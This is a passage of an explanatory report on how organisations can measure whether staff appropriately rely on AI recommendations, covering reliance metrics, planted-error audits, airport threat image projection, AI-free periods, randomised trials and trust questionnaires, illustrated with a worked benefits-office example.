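Campagner and colleagues applied a longer list of measures to four studies of medical diagnosis. They report 330 clinicians and about 15,000 decisions, although the group sizes they list add up to 314. In every study, clinicians diagnosed past cases in an online questionnaire, saw the AI's diagnosis, and could then revise their own. The AI was mostly simulated, and its accuracy ranged from 70% to 80%.

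One of their measures, the influence index, compares how closely the clinicians' answers matched the AI's before and after they saw its advice:

influence index = (agreement of final answers with the AI) − (agreement of first answers with the AI)

Both terms are corrected for chance agreement. In the benefits office, if staff and the AI each approve half of all claims, they would agree on about half by chance. The first answers matched the AI's in 80% of claims, which is 0.60 of the way from chance to perfect agreement. The final answers matched in 93.5%, or 0.87 of the way. The influence index is the difference, 0.27.

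| | Endoscopy | Spinal X-ray | Heart tracing (ECG) | Knee MRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 274 | 7 | 21 | 12 |
| Final answers that matched the AI's | 81% | 72% | 79% | 71% |
| Answers that clinicians changed to match the AI's | 7% | 19% | 10% | 3% |
| Influence index | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.00 |

The X-ray and MRI studies found almost the same rate of agreement with the AI, 72% and 71%, but the X-ray readers changed about one answer in five to match the AI's, whereas the MRI readers changed about one in thirty. A hospital with only the agreement figures would wrongly conclude that the two groups relied on the AI to the same extent. Most of the agreement in the MRI study existed before the radiologists saw any advice, which is unsurprising because they were right 79% of the time on their own and the AI was right 80% of the time.

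The exact values are less certain than this contrast. The highest influence index in the table has the weakest support, because it comes from only 84 decisions (seven orthopaedists reading 12 X-rays each). The zero for MRI is also odd, because Campagner and colleagues report a positive index for all twelve subgroups in that study, from 0.03 to 0.18. It is safer to conclude that the AI had little influence on the radiologists than that it had none.

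An average can also hide large differences between staff. In the ECG study, novices who received only a diagnosis from the AI changed about one answer in four, always to the AI's. Experts, and novices who also received an explanation, changed fewer than one in ten.

The index rises whenever people move towards the AI, even if it is wrong, so it does not show whether the influence was helpful or harmful. To judge that, Campagner and colleagues calculate a separate score that gives credit for switching to right advice and for rejecting wrong advice. Unlike the relative measures, the score also covers cases in which the person and the AI agree from the start. In these cases, the person earns credit only by becoming more confident if both are right, or less confident if both are wrong. A radiologist who is already certain of the right answer therefore earns no credit when the AI agrees, because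 they cannot become more confident.

The score has also proved hard to reproduce. *Calibrating Reliance* (Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, 2026) applies the same formula to largely the same studies, but reports a score of 0.17 for the ECG study, whereas Campagner and colleagues report 0.52. It also proposes grades for the score, under which 0.52 would be "very good" and 0.17 "insufficient". Until researchers explain why the two scores differ, a hospital should not adopt those grades as a target.

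Their simpler counts are more useful. The AI contradicted the clinicians' first answers in 27% of cases. When it did, clinicians kept their answer 72% of the time, averaged across the studies. Ignoring correct advice was more common than adopting wrong advice in every study except the X-ray one, and in the MRI study the odds of ignoring correct advice were about seven times the odds of adopting it. Cabitza and colleagues therefore argue that the usual concern with over-reliance overlooks the larger problem. This may be right for second opinions, where a doctor has already made a diagnosis. But every study asked clinicians to commit to an answer before they saw the AI's, which may have made them less willing to change it.

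### Two faults in one score

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) objects to the usual definition of appropriate reliance because it does not separate two calibration faults, relying on AI too much or too little overall and misjudging individual outputs.

Like other scores based only on outcomes, it also doesn't account for what staff could have known. If a caseworker follows the AI on a type of claim where it is right nine times out of ten, the case it gets wrong counts as over-reliance under this definition.

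Guo and colleagues instead compare staff with an imaginary decision-maker who has the same information and uses it perfectly. Only cases of initial disagreement matter, because otherwise the choice between the AI's answer and one's own makes no difference. The method uses four quantities:

- *R* is the best result that anyone could expect with the information available.
- *R*₀ is the result of always following the AI or always keeping one's own answer, whichever is better.
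- *R*ₘ is the best possible result for someone who follows the AI exactly as often as the staff do.
- *B* is the result that staff achieve.

The difference *R* − *R*₀, written Δ, is the most that anyone could gain by choosing case by case. Guo and colleagues then define

reliance loss = (*R* − *R*ₘ)/Δ and discrimination loss = (*R*ₘ − *B*)/Δ.

Reliance loss is the drop in performance from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss is the drop from following it in the wrong cases.

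Suppose the benefits office collects another 200 disagreements. The AI is right in 30 of the 100 cases that concern self-employed people and in 90 of the 100 that concern other claimants. Because each claim has only two possible answers, the caseworker's first answer is right whenever the AI's is wrong. Staff follow the AI in 70 of the self-employed cases and 80 of the others, but within each type they are no more likely to follow it when it is right than when it is wrong.

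| Right answers | Self-employed (100) | Others (100) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow the AI (*R*₀) | 30 | 90 | 120 |
| Follow the AI only on other claims (*R*) | 70 | 90 | 160 |
| Best possible while following it 150 times (*R*ₘ) | 50 | 90 | 140 |
| What staff achieve (*B*) | 42 | 74 | 116 |

On self-employed claims, staff followed the AI 70 times and were right in 21 of them. They kept their own answer the other 30 times and were right in 21 of those. On other claims, they were right 74 times, 72 of them among the 80 times they followed the AI and 2 among the 20 times they did not.

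Someone who had to follow the AI 150 times would get the most answers right, 140, by following it on all 100 of the other claims and 50 of the self-employed ones. Δ is 40, so the reliance loss is (160 − 140)/40, or 0.5, and the discrimination loss is (140 − 116)/40, or 0.6. The two losses add up to more than 1 because staff did worse than they would have by always following the AI.

The usual measures support opposite conclusions about the same staff. The staff got fewer answers right than the AI alone, which suggests that they should have followed it more. But 57 of their 84 mistakes came from accepting wrong recommendations, which suggests that they should have followed it less. Guo and colleagues find this contradiction in published studies. Under their framework, the staff followed the AI in 75% of disagreements when the best rate was 50%, and they also followed it in the wrong disagreements.

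Relative AI reliance is misleading here too. The staff score 0.78 and the best policy would score 0.75, although the best policy would get 44 more answers right. Its advantage appears in relative self-reliance, where it would score 0.88 and the staff score 0.29. Someone who knew only the type of each claim could not score 1 on both measures, the result some researchers treat as ideal.

### What the two losses can and cannot tell a manager

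Staff can recover the reliance loss of 0.5 only if they follow the AI less in the right cases. If a manager just told them to follow it less, and they cut back equally on both types of claim, from 150 times to 100, they would get about 104 answers right instead of 116. The office should instead explain that the AI is usually wrong about self-employed claims when it disagrees with a caseworker. Until staff can act on that, they would do better following the AI every time. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that a measure aimed at one loss will probably affect the other.

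The results also depend on how the office groups its claims. If it did not distinguish self-employed people from others, the best policy would be to follow the AI every time. Δ would then be 0 and the losses would be undefined. If it treated every claim as its own type, the best policy, chosen with hindsight, would be right in all 200 cases, which no caseworker could have achieved. The losses would then be 0.38 and 0.68. Guo and colleagues deal with this by calculating an upper limit, with each case treated as unique, and a lower limit, with similar cases grouped. An office should choose groups that staff could recognise at the time.

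Guo and colleagues reanalysed three experiments. In one, Bansal and colleagues had participants answer multiple-choice questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with AI advice. Bansal and colleagues had suggested that explanations failed to help because they made people rely on the AI too much. The reanalysis confirmed that participants followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. Telling participants how accurate the AI was overall might therefore have achieved little, whereas helping them recognise its likely mistakes could have achieved much more.

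In another, by Lai and Tan, participants tried to identify fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better than they were that even perfect use of both judgments would hardly have beaten the AI alone. This is worth checking before an organisation spends money on measuring its staff. If perfect use of both would barely improve on the AI, choosing carefully between them can add almost nothing to accuracy, although there may be other reasons to keep a person involved.

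Campagner and colleagues object that Guo and colleagues' definition covers accepting good advice but not rejecting bad advice. This is a fair criticism of the reliance rate on its own, which only counts how often staff follow the AI, but it does not apply to the discrimination loss, which grows every time staff follow a wrong recommendation that they had the information to reject. A more serious limit is that the framework allows only two choices, the AI's answer or one's own, so it cannot represent a caseworker who settles on an amount between the two.

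The simplest approach for a deployer is probably to report relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance separately for each recognisable type of case, with the number of cases behind each figure. The two losses are worth calculating when staff do worse than the AI alone and managers disagree about why.

### The cost of deciding twice

The procedure takes up much of the time AI is supposed to save. Suppose a caseworker needs 20 minutes to decide a claim alone and 12 minutes with the AI's recommendation. Under the two-step procedure, the caseworker spends 20 minutes on the first answer and perhaps 3 more reconsidering it. The total of 23 minutes is almost twice the 12 minutes needed when the recommendation is shown from the start. Over 1,000 claims, the extra 11 minutes per claim add up to about 183 hours. An office could do this for an occasional sample but hardly for all 10,000 claims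 a month.

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, note that in many real settings nobody makes an independent decision before the AI is involved. A fraud investigator, for example, may open a file only because the AI flagged it, and so knows the AI's answer before reading the file. To get an independent first answer, the agency would have to mix flagged and unflagged files and hide which were which.

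Staff may also anchor on their first answer, adjusting it too little when they see new information, as Schoeffer and colleagues warn. This effect could be stronger at work than in an experiment, because a caseworker who changes an answer leaves a record of having been wrong. The office would then find less influence from the AI, and more rejection of correct advice, than occurs when staff see the AI's recommendation from the start.

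Other staff may do the opposite and take little care over an answer they know they can change. A caseworker in a hurry could enter a guess, wait for the recommendation and accept it. The first answers would then understate how well staff can work alone, and the AI would appear to correct many mistakes that a careful caseworker would not have made. First answers entered very quickly would be a warning sign.

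The first answer may also become less independent over time. Von Felten and colleagues noticed that repeated use of the AI could influence the answers participants gave before they saw its advice. If caseworkers learn to expect the AI's recommendations, their first answers will match them more often. The AI's measured influence would then fall even as its real influence grew, and mistakes that staff shared with the AI would look like mistakes they had made independently. An office could check for this by comparing recent first answers with those from new staff or from its early months with the system.

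Finally, making a decision before seeing the AI's answer can change how well people use it. Raees and Papangelis's list of techniques that have improved appropriate reliance includes ones that force people to think before accepting advice. Fogliato and colleagues tested the order directly, in the third experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed. Participants predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Some saw the AI's prediction immediately, while others made their own first. The original study found no clear difference in accuracy. In the reanalysis, those who decided first followed the AI at closer to the ideal rate (a lower reliance loss) but were no better at choosing when to follow it (their discrimination loss was slightly higher).

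An office that uses the procedure only for an audit may therefore measure behaviour that differs from its everyday work. It can check this by assigning claims at random to the two-step procedure or the normal process, then comparing the detection rate and false override rate of the final decisions. Suppose staff catch 50% of errors when they decide twice and 30% in normal work. The audit would then overstate how many errors staff normally catch, but the office would also have found a way to catch more. With about 96 errors in each group, the margin of error on the difference is roughly 14 percentage points, so the office could detect this 20-point gap but not a small one.

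## Testing staff with planted errors and with the AI switched off

When an AI system is rarely wrong, reviewers have to check thousands of cases to learn whether staff catch its mistakes. The benefits office can avoid most of that work by planting errors in cases whose correct answers it already knows. It can also have staff decide some claims without the AI, to find out how well they work alone and whether the AI improves their decisions.

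### How to plant errors

Suppose the office plants 60 wrong recommendations over a year and staff override 42 of them, a detection rate of 70%. A 95% range for the true rate comes from the Wilson formula, which is more reliable for small samples than a simple margin of error:

range = [*p* + *w*²/2*n* ± *w*·√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *w*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *w*²/*n*)

With *p* = 0.70, *n* = 60 and *w* = 1.96, the range is about 57% to 80%. The office can be fairly sure that staff miss at least a fifth of errors like these, but it cannot detect small changes. If staff catch 48 of 60 the following year, the true change could be anything from a fall of 5 percentage points to a rise of 25. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 70% to 80%, the office would need about 290 planted errors each year. The office also learns little about individuals from the test. With 20 caseworkers, each would see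 three planted errors, and someone who caught two of the three could have a true rate anywhere from 21% to 94%.

The test is only as realistic as the planted errors. Mistakes that the AI has really made are the best source, but if the office collects only those that staff noticed, the test will be too easy. The office should also use errors that staff missed and that later came to light in re-reviews or appeals. The mix of errors matters too. In the earlier example, self-employed claims accounted for 60% of the AI's errors, so a test in which they made up only a third of the planted errors would under-represent them.

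| | Planted | Caught | Detection rate | Share of the AI's real errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-employed claims | 20 | 8 | 40% | 60% |
| Other claims | 40 | 34 | 85% | 40% |
| All claims | 60 | 42 | 70% | 100% |

The detection rate is 0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 85%, or 58%, if each type of error is weighted by how often the AI really makes it. The headline figure of 70% is too high because the office planted too many of the errors that staff find easy to catch.

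The office can plant an error in a live claim by changing the AI's recommendation, or it can slip a closed claim with a wrong recommendation into the queue. A closed claim puts no current claimant at risk, but a caseworker who phones the claimant or checks another database will soon notice that something is odd. A live claim is more convincing but needs a reliable way to stop the wrong decision:

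1. Someone outside the team picks the claims at random, leaving out urgent ones, and keeps a list that caseworkers cannot see.
2. The software shows the wrong recommendation, and the caseworker decides the claim as usual.
3. The software holds the decision before any letter or payment goes out.
4. A second caseworker, who has not seen the wrong recommendation, decides the claim again, and only that decision takes effect.
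5. The office removes the planted error from its figures for the AI's accuracy and from any data it uses to retrain the system.

The office should test the hold in step 3 before it plants anything, since a failure there could cost someone their income.

When scoring the test, the office should report the correction rate and the false override rate alongside the detection rate, as it would for the AI's own errors. It can calculate the false override rate from ordinary claims or from planted recommendations that it has confirmed are right.

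In the debrief, each caseworker should see the errors they missed and the evidence that would have exposed them. Immediate feedback is better for learning, but it may let word spread that a test is under way. If the office is mainly interested in the measurement, it can delay feedback until the end of the round.

There is no agreed rule on how often to repeat such a test. Langer and colleagues raise the possibility of testing again after the AI changes or new staff arrive. They also suggest that organisations could start with a checklist and test staff if the result is unclear. A checklist can confirm that staff have a button for overriding the AI, but not that they use it at the right moments, so at least one test seems worthwhile wherever a missed error could seriously harm someone.

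### Threat image projection at airports

Airport security has the longest experience with planted errors. Screeners search X-ray images of bags for weapons and explosives, and threat image projection (TIP) software adds images of threats that are not in the bags. TIP measures how well people find threats, not how well they check an AI's recommendations, but both jobs involve looking for rare problems in a long run of normal cases.

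As it stood on 1 January 2023, the EU's Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998 (European Commission, 2023) did not require X-ray operators to train with threat image projection (TIP). They could instead spend at least six hours in every six months on image training and tests. Those who trained with TIP had to spend at least a third of their working hours on equipment with a library of at least 6,000 images, showing at least 1,500 different threat articles.

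The regulation describes two kinds of image, which resemble the two ways of planting an error in the benefits office. A fictional threat image adds a threat to the X-ray of a real bag. A combined threat image shows a whole, previously recorded bag, and airports can use it only where screeners cannot see the bags going into the machine. The software must not warn screeners of either. It displays a message afterwards, whether the screener caught the threat or missed it. It also displays a message if the screener reacts when no threat was projected, in which case the suspicious item is in the real bag.

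Each screener must undergo a performance evaluation every six months. The screener receives the results. The organisation must use them to plan further training and may consider them when it renews the screener's certificate. These requirements go further than the bank capital rule, which covers only ratings that staff changed, because TIP also records threats that staff missed.

*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that at many airports, screeners whose hit rate (the share of projected threats they catch) falls below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they can screen bags again. In the United States, Transportation Security Administration (TSA) managers must check the results every month and send screeners who score below a secret target for remedial training, according to *Aviation Security*,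 a report by GAO, the federal audit office.

Even with these rules, the TSA struggled to collect the data. HSToday, a trade publication on homeland security, reports that the auditors found airports' results were incomplete in every year from 2009 to 2014, because of incompatible software and a lack of automatic uploading. GAO (2016) recommended that airports submit complete results, by hand if necessary, and has since marked the recommendation as implemented. Staff testing can therefore be required for years without producing reliable national data.

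TIP also tests only part of the job. A screener may spot a gun on the screen, but a colleague may then fail to find it in the bag. The TSA has therefore used role players who carry prohibited items through checkpoints, in about 6,500 tests a year according to GAO. A benefits office could similarly send a fictitious claim through every stage, from application to payment, to see whether an error that one person catches gets corrected.

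### Do the scores reflect real ability?

To find out whether projected threats look real, Riz à Porta and colleagues interviewed nine screeners, then asked 51 others to rate 600 TIP images from one European airport. The raters considered 34% of the images unrealistic because the threat looked wrongly placed or aligned (24%), because no terrorist would hide it there (26%), or both. Threats projected onto loose items in a tray, such as a jacket or a laptop, seemed unrealistic in 65% of cases, compared with 8% for threats inside a bag.

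The screeners at this airport had caught 88% of projected threats. Riz à Porta and colleagues think such hit rates probably overstate how well screeners find real threats, because unrealistic images should be easier to detect. If the screeners had caught every unrealistic image, they would have caught only about 82% of the realistic ones (54 of every 66).

Comparisons between screeners are better supported than absolute detection rates. Riz à Porta and colleagues cite evidence that people who score well on TIP also do well in a separate certification test. A deployer could likewise be more confident in using planted errors to compare teams or interfaces than in using them to claim that "staff catch 70% of the AI's errors".

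Staff may be able to tell that an AI error was planted. A planted recommendation might load more slowly than a genuine one, round numbers differently, or come with an explanation that does not match it. The screeners in the interviews had noticed no such clues outside the image itself, but a deployer should ask its own staff after each round how they spotted the errors, and leave out any that staff recognised as a test.

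### Why frequent planting flatters staff

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner demonstrated it in an experiment published in *Nature* in 2005. Volunteers searched cluttered images for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

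Riz à Porta and colleagues attribute the effect to people becoming less ready to respond, which in signal detection terms is a higher criterion. That change alone can greatly reduce the share of errors caught. The benefits staff who caught 50% of errors and overrode 4.3% of right recommendations had a sensitivity, or ability to tell right recommendations from wrong ones, of 1.71. If their sensitivity stayed the same but they became more reluctant to override, so that they overrode only 1% of right recommendations, they would catch only about 27% of errors.

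Planting errors makes errors more common, which tends to raise the detection rate the office is trying to measure. Suppose the AI is wrong in 0.5% of cases and the office plants all 60 errors in one week, among 2,500 claims. Staff then see about 72 wrong recommendations instead of 12 or 13. If this makes them more alert, the office will overestimate the share of errors they catch in an ordinary week. Spreading the same 60 errors over a year's 120,000 claims would raise the number of wrong recommendations by only a tenth.

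Airports use this effect deliberately. One purpose of TIP is to make threats less rare so that screeners find more of the real ones. Airports plant threats continuously, so the higher frequency is part of normal work. A benefits office could do the same, but its test results would apply only while it kept planting errors at that rate. To measure how much the rate matters, the office could plant more errors in some randomly chosen teams than in others, and use re-reviews to compare how many of the AI's real errors each group catches.

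The prevalence effect is also a reason for caution about published experiments on AI. Participants in the mammography and logic-puzzle experiments saw many wrong suggestions, which may have made them more suspicious than staff who use a system that is nearly always right. But the best evidence for the prevalence effect comes from visual search, and the effect may be weaker or stronger when people check written recommendations.

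### What an AI-free period can reveal

Staff who rely on an AI for months may get worse at the work it does for them, and so less able to notice its mistakes. An office can check for this by having staff work without the AI for a week or so and comparing their decisions with those they made before they had it. The EDPS checklist includes unaided tests of this kind.

The comparison needs a baseline, which the office can collect only before it introduces the AI. Suppose reviewers find that staff decided 860 of 1,000 claims correctly in the month before launch, and 820 of 1,000 in an AI-free week a year later. The measured fall is 4 percentage points, but the true fall could plausibly be between 1 and 7.

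Loss of skill is only one explanation. The later claims may have been harder, or experienced caseworkers may have left. Staff may have been slow with software they had not used for a year, or careless because they expected the AI to return on Monday. New recruits may never have learned to decide claims alone. The office should report their results separately, because they need initial training rather than a refresher.

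A second office that never received the AI would help rule out some of these explanations. If its share of correct decisions fell from 86% to 84% over the same year, about half of the first office's fall probably had nothing to do with the AI.

The best-known evidence of a loss like this comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. Doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. This is a fall of 6 percentage points, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5.

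The study is more relevant than most because it involved experienced professionals treating real patients. But the two groups of patients came from different months, and there were no centres without AI for comparison. Three months also seems a short time to lose a skill, so doctors may instead have paid less attention once they were used to the AI pointing things out. The cause makes little difference to a patient whose doctor works without AI that day, but it determines the remedy for a hospital. A lapse in attention might disappear after a few days without AI, while a lost skill would require practice.

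Switching the AI off for a period does not show whether staff catch its errors. A caseworker may decide claims well alone but accept whatever the AI recommends. Comparing weeks with and without the AI is also a poor way to measure its benefit, because those weeks differ in other ways.

### Assigning cases at random to AI or no AI

Random assignment of cases removes most of those differences. The Wisconsin bail trial and the Swedish breast-screening trial both used it, and both measured the net effect of giving professionals the AI, including any errors it caused them to make.

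An office can learn more from such a trial if it also runs the AI on the claims that staff decide alone, without showing anyone the result. Reviewers can then sort the claims in both groups by whether the AI was right. Suppose the office assigns 1,000 claims to each group, 80 of which the AI gets wrong.

| Share of claims that staff decided correctly | Without the AI | With the AI |
|---|---|---|
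| AI right (920 claims in each group) | 770 (84%) | 875 (95%) |
| AI wrong (80 claims in each group) | 50 (63%) | 20 (25%) |
| All claims | 820 (82%) | 895 (89.5%) |

The AI raises the share of correct decisions by 7.5 percentage points overall (plausible range about 4 to 11). That average does not show the harm on claims the AI gets wrong, where it lowers the share by about 38 points (plausible range about 23 to 52).

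These are the same totals as in the example where caseworkers recorded a first answer and then a final one. Here nobody decides a claim twice, which avoids the distortions of that procedure. But the office learns only about groups of claims, so it cannot tell which caseworker changed a right answer to a wrong one on a particular claim.

A trial also does not show whether staff improve on the AI's decisions. To find out, the office has to compare staff decisions with the AI's own, as in the earlier example.

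Repeated trials can be misleading if staff lose skill. Suppose that staff with the AI decide 89.5% of claims correctly every year, while the unaided figure falls from 86% in the first year to 82% in the second. The measured benefit of the AI more than doubles, from 3.5 points to 7.5, although decisions made with the AI are no better. An office that saw only the growing benefit might conclude that the AI was improving. It can avoid this mistake by comparing each year's results with the baseline from before launch.

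Random assignment by claim can also distort the results, because a caseworker who switches all day between working with and without the AI may apply what they have learned from it to the unaided claims, or resent those claims and rush them. Assigning whole teams avoids this, but a trial with only a few teams may mostly measure differences in skill between them.

### An accidental test in child welfare

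Software faults sometimes test staff in ways that would be too risky to try deliberately. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied one such fault in the Allegheny County child-welfare tool described earlier. From August 2016, the tool gave workers at the county's hotline a risk score from 1 to 20 for each report. If the predicted risk of a child's removal from home was high enough, the software labelled the report a "mandatory" investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close it.

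The county later discovered that the software had miscalculated some of the scores because database queries had wrongly returned zeros for parts of a family's history. Most of the errors were small. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen. Their data covered 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017, before and after the tool was introduced.

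Workers did use the tool. They investigated about 45% of reports in both periods, but the share rose from 58% to 71% among those that deserved the mandatory label. They also departed from it more often when it was wrong:

- Among reports with scores from 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, and around 30% of the others.
- They investigated 66% of all reports that carried the mandatory label, but only 57% of those that carried it by mistake. In other words, they overrode 43% of the wrong labels and fewer than 34% of the right ones.
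- Reports that deserved the label led to an investigation about equally often whatever score the worker saw, even when the removal score was more than 12 points too low.

Workers were much better at correcting scores that were too low than scores that were too high. Except among the highest scores, they appeared to investigate about as often when a score was inflated as when it was correct.

Investigators' later decisions support the workers' judgment. Among families with scores from 11 to 15 whose reports workers sent for investigation, the agency offered services to more than half of those whose scores were too low and to 15% of the others. As with refused loans, nobody knows what investigators would have found in the reports that workers closed.

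The workers may not have known that anything was wrong with the scores. A worker who relied mainly on the call and the family's records would have investigated a serious case whether or not the score was correct. That is appropriate reliance in the sense of reaching the right decision, but it is not evidence that the worker would notice a fault and report it. Nobody seems to have identified this fault at the time from the scores alone.

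De-Arteaga and colleagues also defined "wrong" narrowly, comparing each score with the one the model should have produced, not with what happened to the child. Workers could look up the correct family history in the county's data system, which made the fault easier to overcome than an error the model makes with correct data. They had also learned to screen calls before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well. Tests with the AI switched off could answer this kind of question.

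Other deployers can prepare for such accidents cheaply by storing every output exactly as staff saw it, together with the version of the system that produced it. After fixing a fault, they can recalculate the outputs and see how staff handled the wrong ones. A system outage can similarly serve as an unplanned AI-free period, although staff may postpone difficult cases until the system is back.

### Deceiving staff and withholding a useful aid

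Planted errors deceive staff, at least for a while. The usual reply is that the deception is much milder if staff know that some outputs will be false, though not which ones, as with TIP at airports. Knowing this may make them more alert, but that matters less if the planting is permanent. It would be worse if a caseworker noticed a real error, assumed it was a test and did nothing more about it. Staff should therefore report every suspected error in the same way, and someone should tell them promptly if it was real.

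The tests could also damage staff's justified trust in the AI. If the AI is wrong in 0.5% of cases and the office plants errors in another 5%, staff will encounter about eleven times as many errors as the AI makes. They may then reject good recommendations, which would harm claimants. Planting only a few errors, spaced widely, reduces this problem, as does a debrief that separates planted errors from the AI's own. An office should plant fewer errors if its false override rate rises after a round of tests.

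Staff may care more about how managers use the scores than about the deception itself. Riz à Porta and colleagues argue that regular feedback can motivate screeners, particularly if the images seem realistic enough for the scores to be fair. A caseworker who could lose their job for missing two planted errors out of three would have good reason to object, because chance plays a large part in that result. Scores from small samples are suitable for training and for assessing the AI's interface, but not for discipline. Whether staff must consent to such monitoring depends on employment and data protection law.

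A more serious objection is that planted errors could reach the public. De-Arteaga and colleagues say that a randomised trial of wrong scores would not have been ethically feasible at the hotline, where a missed report could leave a child in danger. Tests with invented calls would be safe, but the researchers point out that workers may behave differently when no real child is involved. A hotline could still replay closed cases in training sessions and accept some loss of realism. A benefits office can go further and use live claims, because holding a decision delays the claimant only briefly, and the office can exclude anyone who would be harmed by waiting.

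Switching the AI off also harms people if the AI is useful. In the trial above, staff made 75 more mistakes on the 1,000 claims they decided alone than on the 1,000 they decided with the AI. Before the trial, the office could fairly say that it did not know whether the AI helped, so it was not knowingly treating either group of claimants worse. Each trial that confirms the benefit makes this harder to say.

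The office can keep the measurement and avoid most of the harm by running the AI after staff decide unaided but before their decisions take effect. A second caseworker then reviews every claim on which the AI and the staff disagree. With the figures above, they would disagree on 200 of the 1,000 unaided claims, so the office would need 200 extra reviews. This works only if there is time for the reviews, which a benefits office usually has and an emergency department often does not. Where a delay would be dangerous and the AI has clearly proved useful, staff can instead practise without it on past cases.

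## Questionnaires and traces of checking

Re-reviews, planted errors and trials all take staff time, so many deployers will look first at evidence that is quicker to collect. A trust questionnaire takes a few minutes, and an office's software may already record how long a caseworker spent on a claim and which documents they opened. Questionnaires and software records don't directly measure whether staff catch errors, but they can help explain a detection rate or indicate a change between audits.

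### Trust questionnaires

The most common questionnaire is the Trust in Automation scale, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. It has 12 statements, such as "I am confident in the system" and "The system is deceptive". Respondents rate each one from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely").

The scale is popular, but its foundations are weak. Jian and colleagues asked university students how closely certain words related to trust, then built the scale from clusters of those words. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) says they did not validate the result. An expert review in HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation* (2025) adds that they did not report how they turned the words into statements. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues found in *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’?* that the scale tends to produce positive ratings, so an average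 above the midpoint does not necessarily mean that staff trust the system.

Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of the scale for AI in *To Trust or Distrust AI*. They showed 1,485 people in the United States videos of a self-driving car and a chatbot, one behaving well and the other badly. The original scoring method reverses the five negative statements and averages all 12 into a single trust score, but the answers did not fit that method. Separate scores for trust and distrust fitted better, although they still missed one of the researchers' three criteria. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025) found the same split but warns that it could result from mixing positive and negative statements. Reporting both scores takes an office no extra work, so it may as well do so.

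In the study by Scharowski and colleagues, average trust was 4.57 for a chatbot that answered correctly and 2.00 for one that answered wrongly. But the second chatbot made obvious errors, such as claiming that 50 is bigger than 5,000. A scale that distinguishes these two chatbots may not distinguish a system that is right 92% of the time from one that is right 84%.

Twelve statements are too many for a weekly survey, so *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* also offers a short version:

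- "I am confident in the AI assistant."
- "The AI assistant is reliable."
- "I can trust the AI assistant."

In two experiments with about 180 people each, half of the participants answered the short version. Their answers distinguished between good and bad systems and predicted whether they said they would follow the AI's recommendation. But participants only read descriptions of an AI system, and nobody observed whether they would follow it. The researchers had also chosen the three statements partly because they correlated with such intentions in earlier experiments. The result therefore shows that the short version can replace the long one, but not that either predicts behaviour at work.

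### Why a trust score cannot show calibration

Suppose staff in two benefits offices give their AI systems an average trust score of 5.5 out of 7, but one system is right 92% of the time and the other 70%. At least one group must be poorly calibrated, but the scores do not show which, because nobody knows what accuracy a score of 5.5 should correspond to. The score of 4.57 for the chatbot that answered correctly is hard to interpret for the same reason. It might be too low, or it might reflect sensible caution after one short video.

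Researchers usually work around this by comparing trust scores for a more reliable system and a less reliable one. If people trust the more reliable one more, the researchers conclude that trust is calibrated. Wischnewski and colleagues object that this is only a relative measure, because people could rank two systems correctly and still trust both too much.

A deployer can use the same comparison as a rough warning. If an update reduces the AI's accuracy from 92% to 84% and the average trust score stays at 5.5, staff have probably not noticed the change. If the score falls to 5.0, they may have noticed, but the deployer cannot tell whether a half-point drop is the right amount.

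### Asking staff how often the AI is right

A better question uses the same unit as the measurement: "Out of 100 recommendations on self-employed claims, how many do you think are correct?" The office asks this for each type of case, then subtracts the measured accuracy from the average estimate:

gap = average estimate − measured accuracy

The gap is positive when staff overestimate the AI and negative when they underestimate it. In the benefits office, the AI is right on 76% of self-employed claims and 96% of others. Suppose staff answer as follows.

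| | Self-employed claims | Other claims | All claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations per month | 2,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |
| Average staff estimate | 90% | 91% | 90.8% |
| Measured accuracy | 76% | 96% | 92% |
| Gap (percentage points) | +14 | −5 | −1.2 |
| Errors staff expect | 200 | 720 | 920 |
| Errors the AI makes | 480 | 320 | 800 |

Staff estimate the AI's overall accuracy almost exactly, but they expect fewer than half the errors it makes on self-employed claims and more than twice the errors it makes on other claims. Asking only about the AI in general would have missed both mistakes. The remedy is also clearer than with a trust score, because the office can tell staff the two accuracy figures.

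The office should look at individual answers as well as the average. If half the staff estimate 96% for self-employed claims and half estimate 56%, the average matches the measured accuracy of 76%, although everyone is wrong by 20 points. Averaging the size of each person's gap, ignoring its direction, would reveal this. If the measured accuracy comes from 400 re-reviewed self-employed claims, its margin of error is about 4 points, so a gap of 14 points is well outside it but a gap of 3 could be chance.

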